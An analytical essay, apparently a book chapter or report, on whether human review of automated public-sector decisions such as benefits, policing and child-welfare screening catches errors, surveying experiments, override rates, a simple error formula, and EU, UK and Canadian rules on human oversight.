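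Mittelsteadt accepts that technical skill is in short supply, citing a survey in which 87 per cent of US government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. His examples concern national policy on AI, so they don't directly show what happens in a benefits office, but his argument applies well there too. MiDAS ran as its designers intended. Its worst faults were mistakes about unemployment, such as assuming that somebody who earns $9,000 in a quarter earns it evenly. A team made up only of software engineers could have tested the program for months without finding these mistakes.

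### Can AI tools replace the missing skill?

AI models can now read a large program, explain it in plain language, and write and run thousands of tests far faster than a person. This gives agencies that cannot hire programmers a new way to check their systems. Without knowing any code, an official with the MiDAS logic trees could ask a model to list every route to a finding of fraud, and would learn that one route is failing to answer a letter. The official could also ask the model to create a test case in which a worker is laid off in the fourth week of a quarter, run it, and see the system report weeks of undeclared earnings.

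The tool still needs something to compare the program with. The agency's own policy was to spread earnings over a quarter, so a tool that checked MiDAS's code against that policy would have found no fault. Somebody would have had to ask whether the policy matched the law and the way people are paid. A good model might well flag that issue unprompted. But the agency ignored Geskey's objections, and it might have ignored a machine's warning too, even a better-written one. A tool also can't read code that a supplier refuses to hand over.

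An official who can't read code also has to decide how far to trust the tool. If the official simply accepts its report, they are relying on a second system they can't check. One way to test the tool is to plant known errors in a copy of the program. If the agency plants 20 and the tool finds 18, the official has a rough idea of how much the tool misses, without having to understand how it works. The result depends on which errors the agency plants. If all 20 are slips in the code, a high score is little evidence that the tool would catch faults like the missing diabetes rule in Arkansas. The agency needs people who know the clients to think of faults of that kind.

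Using a second AI tool to check the first has limited value. If one company's model writes the benefits software and another company's model checks it, both may misread an ambiguous clause in the same way, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Officials could then mistake the models' agreement for evidence that the reading is correct.

AI tools can therefore make up for much of the shortage of people who read code, but they increase the need for people who can recognize a right answer, and automation tends to remove the work that trains them. An agency could deliberately keep some of that work. For example, each caseworker could decide 20 ordinary claims a month from the file, without seeing the system's output. New staff would learn what normal claims look like, and the agency would collect independently decided cases for testing both its system and its checking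 tools. With 50 caseworkers and half an hour per file, this would take 500 hours a month, and an agency that bought its system to save staff time would have to justify those hours in every budget.

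## When officials follow a system's output and when they overrule it

Caseworkers who have kept their own judgement will sometimes disagree with the system. When they do, at least one of the two is wrong, so the value of having a person in the process depends on when that person overrules the system. An official who always defers merely approves the system's decisions, but overruling it on a hunch can make those decisions worse.

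Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's bad advice despite evidence against it. It also leads them to miss problems that the system failed to flag, because they take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Officials prone to selective adherence follow the machine mainly when its advice matches their own views. Those who show algorithm aversion reject advice that would have improved the decision, often after seeing the system make a mistake that they would have forgiven in a colleague. The same caseworker can show all of these patterns in one week, depending on the claimant, the time of day and recent news coverage.

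### Workload, blame and the screen

Accepting an output usually takes one click, while disputing it may take a phone call, a note on the file and a supervisor's approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A caseworker with forty files waiting has a stronger reason to save effort than the participants did. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, cites research suggesting that Spanish police officers question their risk-scoring tool less when their workload rises.

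Fear of blame can lead officials to follow a system's output even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a caseworker thinks a flagged claim is 70 per cent likely to be honest. If they clear it and it turns out to be fraudulent, the file shows who overruled the computer. If they confirm the flag and the claim was honest, the mistake looks like the system's, and it may come to light only if the claimant appeals. A caseworker who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore confirm the flag. Training about automation bias won't help, because this caseworker already doubts the output. They need a manager who is willing to defend a reasonable override that went badly.

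Officials can also overrule a system to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) points out that American child welfare agencies attract criticism both for taking children from their parents and for failing to protect children who later die. An official who remembers the last such death may well send an investigator to a family with a low risk score.

The way a score appears also matters. If caseworkers see it before they open the file, it may affect how they read everything else. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with about 850 participants, the advice appeared automatically. It made people about 33 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement and lowered the share of correct answers by 20 points. Higher stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to about 13 points but did little to restore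 people's willingness to say that they didn't know. The participants weren't officials, but a confident score could easily have a similar effect on caseworkers by making it seem unnecessary to ask for another document before deciding.

### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people making public decisions defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the prediction, and a second study found the same result. The first study had 605 participants and the second had 904.

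The experiment compared deference to an algorithm with deference to a human expert, so the result could have been the same even if people deferred far too much to both. It can't show whether people would have decided better with no prediction at all, which is what a benefits office needs to know about its caseworkers, since they usually have no expert offering a rival prediction.

The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence, meaning that they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. In a third study, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal,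 and suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal. A single study at one moment can't separate this explanation from two others, that civil servants are simply more careful than the public or that they recognised what the experiment was about.

Dutch police officers did show something close to selective adherence. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and varied whether its recommendation matched their professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and the explanations had no effect on their trust. This habit is reassuring when the officer is right and the system is wrong, but it also means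 that a fair system won't change what a prejudiced officer does.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested that second possibility in the summer of 2023, in an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so some choices were better than others, and participants earned more for choosing well.

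About a third of the participants decided without a model. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Even when a model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, hardly more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model, so on individual choices their behaviour looks like algorithm aversion.

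The grades still changed who got the jobs and loans. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair model and turned into a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model didn't reduce bias by nationality. A system can therefore shift the overall pattern of decisions even if the people using it reject much of its advice and could each truthfully say they made up their own mind.

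In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they preferred men, or Germans, chose them more often, and this link was equally strong with either model and with none. The AI neither restrained nor encouraged the prejudices participants brought to the task. The researchers conclude that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences, which is more than their data support. In its own summary of the experiment, the Commission states that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025), and the results support this for these participants.

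In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said that when they faced such choices at work, they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a system and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Caseworkers often lack this feedback too. If they refuse a claim and never hear of it again, they cannot find out whether the refusal was right.

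Professionals seem to defer less than the members of the public in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no knowledge of the tasks they were given, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the evidence was much weaker in studies that did find it among such experts. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were also less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the public. The paper credits training and habituation, but West Point also selects its cadets carefully, which may explain some of the difference.

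### Chatbot advice to caseworkers

Generative AI gives advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons, which could make its mistakes harder to spot. Few experiments have tested this on public officials. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run for the Central Bank of Ireland, but it measured how well people performed complex tasks with the technology, not how often they accepted its mistakes.

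In the most informative recent experiment, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) recruited 125 caseworkers who do similar work for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food stamps, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a pensioner can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had fixed in advance how many of the 45 suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

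Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49 per cent of the questions right on average. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, averaged 57 per cent. Those with the most accurate chatbots, which made at most two mistakes, averaged 76 per cent.

The results for individual questions are more worrying. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw no suggestion got 38 per cent right. A right suggestion raised the figure to 73 per cent, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5 per cent. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut the share of correct answers from 75 per cent without a suggestion to about 30 per cent. Many caseworkers evidently got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own.

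Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Those with a perfect chatbot got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right, although they could have got them all right by copying its answers. Their main difficulty was telling good advice from bad, rather than trusting the chatbot too much or too little. They said they followed about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and this didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04).

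The caseworkers would probably do better at work than they did in the experiment. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, deliberately chose difficult questions, and tested them on only one of the many programmes they deal with. Officials who decide food stamp claims all day would know the rules better. Of the participants, 37 per cent failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, arguing that caseworkers are often distracted at work too, which seems reasonable.

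### Override rates in real offices

Experimenters know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors or know the right answers. In a working office, usually nobody knows this, so researchers and journalists count how often officials change the output. These *override rates* come from real cases that have consequences, but they are easy to misread.

From 2014, Polish job centres used 24 pieces of data to sort each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could overrule the computer's choice, but early statistics showed they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each case in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

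The clerks may have deferred to their managers and the rulebook more than to the computer, although this looks like automation bias. They seem to have had a low opinion of the system. In the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent of them concluded that it should change. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

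Clerks could also influence the result without overriding it. In the interview, they had to choose one of 22 set answers to record what a person said was the main obstacle to finding work. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions may have been adjusted to what the unemployed person hoped for. A clerk who picks the answer that leads to the desired profile doesn't need to overrule the computer, and the case will appear in the statistics as agreement.

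Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system produces a risk level that determines the protection she receives. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials still put the acceptance rate at about 95 per cent. They may have had new data or been repeating the old figure.

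Eticas infers that the police treat the score as more than a recommendation and are handing their judgement over to it. That may be right, but Eticas also reports the 95 per cent of scores left unchanged as "95% of police officers", which is a different claim. If officers change 5 per cent of scores, every officer might change one in twenty, or a few might change many and the rest none. An agency would need the figure for each officer to know whether its staff were checking the scores.

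It is also hard to tell from what happened to the women afterwards whether officers should have changed their scores. The Star cites interior ministry figures showing that about 8 per cent of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those at "low" risk reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, and in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. These figures give good reason to doubt that women with the lowest scores are safe enough to be given so little protection, but they don't show which scores an attentive officer should have raised. If 14 in 100 women at low risk suffer further harm, an officer would have to pick out those 14 using facts that the questionnaire missed. High scores are just as hard to judge, because if police protect a woman and nothing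 happens to her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

American judges overrule their systems much more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, describes the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants awaiting trial, followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no score. Another study in the review found that automated recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. *Man and machine* therefore finds no sign in the available research that judges rely too much on these tools.

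That conclusion probably doesn't extend to job centres. Judges have security and status, and the law expects them to reach their own decisions. Polish clerks, who had queues to serve and supervisors to answer to, had far less protection. The contrast suggests that override rates depend at least as much on an official's position as on psychology, although the Polish and American systems also differ in many other ways.

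Frequent overrides aren't necessarily a good sign. *Man and machine* describes research in which judges' departures from sentencing recommendations varied with the offender's age, marital status, employment and race, with longer sentences for black offenders. In a study of 62 judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some made better decisions than the algorithm and others made worse ones, though both groups used information that the algorithm lacked. The judges who did better were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how someone will behave before trial.

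An override rate cannot show whether officials are checking well. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and two reviewers each overrule it in 50 cases, an override rate of 5 per cent. The first reviewer is perfect, changing exactly the 50 wrong decisions and leaving no errors. The second picks 50 cases at random and, on average, corrects two or three errors and spoils 47 or 48 right decisions, leaving about 95 errors.

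*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that agencies should monitor override rates and treat an official who never overrides the system as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. This is sound if the official has handled enough cases and the agency knows roughly how often the system is wrong. At an error rate of 5 per cent, an official who accepts 1,000 outputs in a row has let about 50 errors through, but one who accepts 20 in a row may have met only one error or none. The paper also suggests looking for approvals that come too fast for anyone to have read the file. This is more useful because it doesn't require an estimate of the system's accuracy.

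### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Field studies usually lack a list of a system's wrong outputs, but a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers one. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool assists by scoring the family's risk from public records. For a time, the fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and examined what the screeners had done.

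The screeners' decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if an override needed a supervisor's approval. They often overrode these scores without knowing there was a fault.

This is probably the best evidence that front-line officials can catch a system's errors in real work. Unlike the Dutch and Arkansas officials, the screeners had information of their own. They could compare the score with the family's history and the caller's account of what was happening to the child. The fault also produced the kind of error that is easiest to notice, a score that didn't match the family. An error built into the model, such as a tendency to overrate the risk in every poor family, would look normal because screeners would see it every day.

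Screeners seem to have corrected some errors of that kind as well. Saxena and Guha cite later research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. They also cite Kawakami and colleagues, who found that screeners received minimal information from the county about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a kind of game of working out together what changed the score.

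The county had bought the tool partly to make screeners' decisions less subjective, but then relied on the screeners to correct it. These studies don't establish that the screeners made better decisions overall than a tool without the fault would have. They also cover only one county, where screeners spoke with callers and had the authority to disagree with the tool.

### When review adds errors

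Whether review improves decisions depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how good the reviewers are. For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers are enough to work out the result. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of these errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. The errors left after review are the ones that reviewers missed plus the ones that they added:

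final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of those errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the right outputs will correct 15 errors, miss 35 and add 19. That leaves 54 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5 to 5.4 per cent, even though the reviewers accepted 98 per cent of the system's right outputs.

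Review reduces errors only if reviewers catch more errors than they add, so *eh* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, *h*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With an error rate of 5 per cent, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The reviewers in the example are only 15 times as likely, so they add more errors than they catch.

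The same reviewers would be useful with a worse system and harmful with a better one:

| Errors before review | *h*/*f* must exceed | Errors after review (*h* = 30%, *f* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.7% |

If an agency improves its system but doesn't change its review procedure, reviews that used to catch mistakes can start to cause them. Managers are unlikely to notice, because the reviewers are working exactly as they did before.

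The food stamps experiment gives rough estimates of *h* and *f*. Caseworkers got 18.5 per cent of the questions right after a wrong suggestion (*h*) and 27 per cent wrong after a right one (*f*). With these values, review would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong on about 60 per cent of the questions or more. Gosciak and colleagues found that a real chatbot built for such caseworkers answered 85 per cent of their questions correctly. If caseworkers checked its answers with the same *h* and *f*, the error rate would rise from 15 to about 35 per cent. Officials with a rulebook and more experience of the programme should do much better. The caseworkers in the experiment made even more mistakes when they worked alone, so the calculation doesn't mean that they were better off without the chatbot.

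Where *h*/*f* is too low, agencies can often reduce errors by limiting human review to fewer cases instead of dropping it. Suppose the system in the first example refuses 200 of the 1,000 claims and is wrong about 40 of them, and approves the other 800 and is wrong about 10. If reviewers look only at the refusals, they catch 12 of the 40 errors and add about 3, so the total falls from 50 errors to about 41. The reviewers are no more accurate than before, but they now check only the decisions the system often gets wrong, and they can't overturn any of the 790 correct approvals.

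The formula also counts all errors equally, which few people would do. Wrongly stopping a family's only income is worse than paying a week's benefit to someone who wasn't entitled to it. An agency might reasonably accept a few more mistaken payments if review prevented even a small number of wrongful refusals, but whoever sets the threshold in the software shouldn't be left to decide how many. A reviewer may also owe the claimant a hearing regardless of its effect on the error rate, and some laws require a person to review the decision.

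Few agencies could put their own figures into the formula, because they record overrides but not whether the overrides were right. They could find out by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again from the file, without seeing the system's output or the first caseworker's decision. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 system errors, enough for a rough estimate of *h*. A cheaper method is to put known wrong outputs into caseworkers' queues and stop any resulting letters before they go out. The agency would have to do this without warning and keep doing it, since people who know a test is under way will read their files more carefully during it.

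## Laws that require a human to review automated decisions

Many laws already require *human review*, in which a person examines an automated output before or after it takes effect. Legislators hope that reviewers will catch mistakes, and they want people who lose a benefit to have someone to argue with. But few agencies know whether their reviewers correct more errors than they add. The laws vary widely in what they require of reviewers.

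### Rules against decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the exception for national law. Dutch law, for example, lets them automate a decision that a public task requires, such as a speeding fine, provided it doesn't rest on profiling.

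Article 22 of the GDPR covers fixed rules as well as trained models, so it would apply to a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which the EU's AI Act probably would not cover. But it is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can argue that its caseworkers make the decisions, even if all they do is click "confirm".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA treated its weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. But lenders usually can't explain a score they receive from another company, so the applicant had nobody to question. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. According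 to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The ruling concerned a private company, but the reasoning should also apply to public bodies. A job centre whose clerks almost never overruled the computer, as happened in Poland, would struggle to show that the clerks had made the decisions. The court did not say how much an official must rely on a score before the rule applies. Article 22 may also change, since the European Commission has proposed revising it. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their position on amending data protection law, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next.

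Britain rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement, a phrase ministers can define further by regulation. The Act permits many more automated decisions than before, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. But the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human to intervene if they ask. Patti Jo Cahoo in Michigan had stopped reading the account where MiDAS posted its questions, so a right that depends on asking would have done little for her.

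Canada's directive on automated decisions binds federal agencies. If a decision is likely to have a high or very high impact, the directive's 2021 text requires human intervention at specific points during the process, and a human must make the final decision. Agencies may automate decisions with less impact.

### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and agencies

The AI Act regulates the conditions in which a reviewer works. For "high-risk" systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, it divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, such as an agency that uses it.

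The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in design and context, and that the duty of awareness will be hard to enforce; a warning on the login screen might satisfy it.

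For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each person catches 60 per cent of false matches, 16 per cent get past two people who work independently, but 40 per cent get past if the second simply signs off on the first's decision. But national or EU law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

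Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The Polish clerks had little authority or support, so it is useful that the law requires both. How much these requirements achieve depends on what regulators accept as proof. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, reports that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

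None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days before. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits or assisting the police;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products;
- 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already have when the duties start, unless a significant change of design brings them in sooner.

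The same regulation relaxed the AI literacy duty. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "effectively" means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

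### Green's case against relying on review

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks most such rules rest on a mistake about what people can do. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he collected 41 documents from around the world. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American courts and child welfare. He sorted them by what they chiefly ask for:

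| Form of oversight | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions *solely* by machine, or safeguards for people subject to them | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| People keep their *discretion* | 14 | Canada's directive |
| Human involvement must be *meaningful* | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions changes little because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public uses. Where no person does, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Twelve of the laws give people a right to human intervention after the decision, but people have to know about the right and use it, and the harm may already have happened by then.

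Discretion helps only if officials can tell which outputs are wrong, and Green finds that they usually can't. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number detained, and they were often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

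The documents that call for meaningful involvement don't define it, but Green finds three requirements in them. Reviewers must be free to disagree with the system, they must understand it, and they must consider everything relevant to the case. Most reviewers are already free to disagree and, on his evidence, use that freedom badly. Explanations meant to help them understand the system can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Considering everything relevant is difficult because a score changes what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, such as a defendant's interest in staying free. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

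Green attributes much of this to the task itself. An agency adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the staff to catch its mistakes. This is less contradictory if the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. The call screeners in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, probably because they had heard the caller's account. Green cites the study of these screeners in a single sentence that contrasts it with others. His evidence seems to me strong for reviewers who see only the score and the data behind it, but much weaker for those with information of their own.

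### False security and the moral crumple zone

Requiring review that doesn't work can do harm, because it reassures people who might otherwise have rejected the system. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court had doubts about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their discretion and saw a list of the concerns about it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it may not change any sentence, and that if it may change some, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply. The court could have answered that judges may properly use a score to settle a close case, but then it would have needed to know how good the score was.

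The requirement also affects who takes the blame. In Detroit, the police arrested a black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called the investigative work "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department had adopted it although many people opposed it. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible.

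The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such officers a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the people who chose it. Agency leaders can then blame the operator for failures while still praising the system for its successes. Before any accident, Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, while describing it to critics as only a "second opinion" for its staff.

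### Making the agency prove its case first

Green would shift the burden to the agency rather than remove the human and let the system run. The agency would have to justify the system in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the system is. For the others, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the system. That trust would depend on rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, whether the code and data are open, and how much harm a mistake would do.

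| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **System is trustworthy** | The system decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **System is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

The agency must show that people and the system can work together wherever it plans to have them do so. Green proposes testing this first in quick experiments with laypeople, then in laboratory tests with the officials who will do the job. Green also proposes monitoring after launch, for example to see whether overrides differ by race.

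A test of human review needs to compare at least three error counts. Suppose an agency takes 1,000 old cases with known answers. Caseworkers alone get 120 wrong, the system alone gets 80 wrong, and caseworkers using the system get 95 wrong. Caseworkers make 25 fewer errors with the system than without it, but 15 more than the system makes alone. If the agency compared only the 120 with the 95, it would wrongly conclude that human review had improved the decisions.

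The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department already needs a written report, a public meeting on it and the council's consent before it can use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the procedure used for new US regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments. If Arkansas had followed such a procedure for its home-care formula, someone with diabetes might have asked whether it accounted for their condition.

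The proposal also has problems. Decisions that caseworkers make without algorithms never have to pass the test, so a poor system of human judgement can survive because nobody has measured it. Small councils could not afford the experiments unless they shared them. Approval by elected members is a weak check if they think algorithms are not their concern, as some of the Dutch councillors in Renkema and Muis's classes did.

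### Designing a review that can work

A person with the power to decide is valuable even if they don't reduce the error rate. In Michigan, an official who could act on Kevin Grifka's pay stubs would have settled his case in five minutes. This is a much stronger argument for review when someone disputes a decision and brings new facts than for having an official approve every output in advance.

Time limits how many decisions a person can review before they take effect. A caseworker who must approve 60 proposed decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 25 minutes, the caseworker can review only 18 a day. If 10 of the 60 are refusals, the caseworker could read all 10, plus a random sample of 8 of the 50 approvals, and let the other 42 through unread. Over 20 working days the sample would cover 160 approvals, enough to reveal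 a large rise in errors, and the agency would be honest about which files nobody had read.

*Authority* means being able to change the result without facing a penalty or extra work. Green lists written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the mechanisms worth testing. Both might stop careless overrides, but they would also discourage justified ones. An agency could also require reasons for a random share of acceptances. Green considers it more promising to have reviewers make a provisional decision before they see the system's suggestion, which has improved results in experiments. This would take up most of the time the agency hoped to save, so it suits refusals better than every case.

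*Seeded test cases*, the planted wrong outputs suggested earlier, show whether human review is working. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a bag. If a benefits office seeded 60 wrong outputs over a year and its staff caught 18, it would know that they catch 30 per cent, give or take 12 points. Using this figure to punish individual caseworkers would create another crumple zone, because it is rough and measures the whole office.

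### A rival account of where people must remain

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, start from the worry that nobody will answer for the outcome. They use the term "ethics sink" for a structure in which responsibility is lost, which forms when people treat an AI system as if it could bear responsibility. They argue that it can't, because accountability depends on penalties that the person being held to account reliably wants to avoid. Officials care about their jobs and their freedom, but an operator can reset or delete whatever makes a program respond to a penalty.

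Every outcome therefore needs a human who had a real choice and has something to lose. This gives a neat test for the moral crumple zone, whose occupants have something to lose but no choice. The framework sets three conditions:

1. Clear and just lines of accountability run from every decision to human beings, and through them to elected officials.
2. People can verify that the system works correctly.
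3. The agency introduces AI only where it harms neither *legitimacy*, the faithful execution of the law, nor *stewardship*, the long-term stability of public institutions.

This view requires people to remain where someone can answer for the result, which may be in the director's office, but it doesn't require a person to approve each case. It also requires enough officials with different moral outlooks, because they correct one another and question bad instructions. An agency that hands their discretion to a single system loses that check. The view implies that the Michigan staff's reluctance to find fraud, which the state's consultants regarded as a culture to change, helped keep the agency safe. That effect would be hard to detect from error rates or through Green's experiments.

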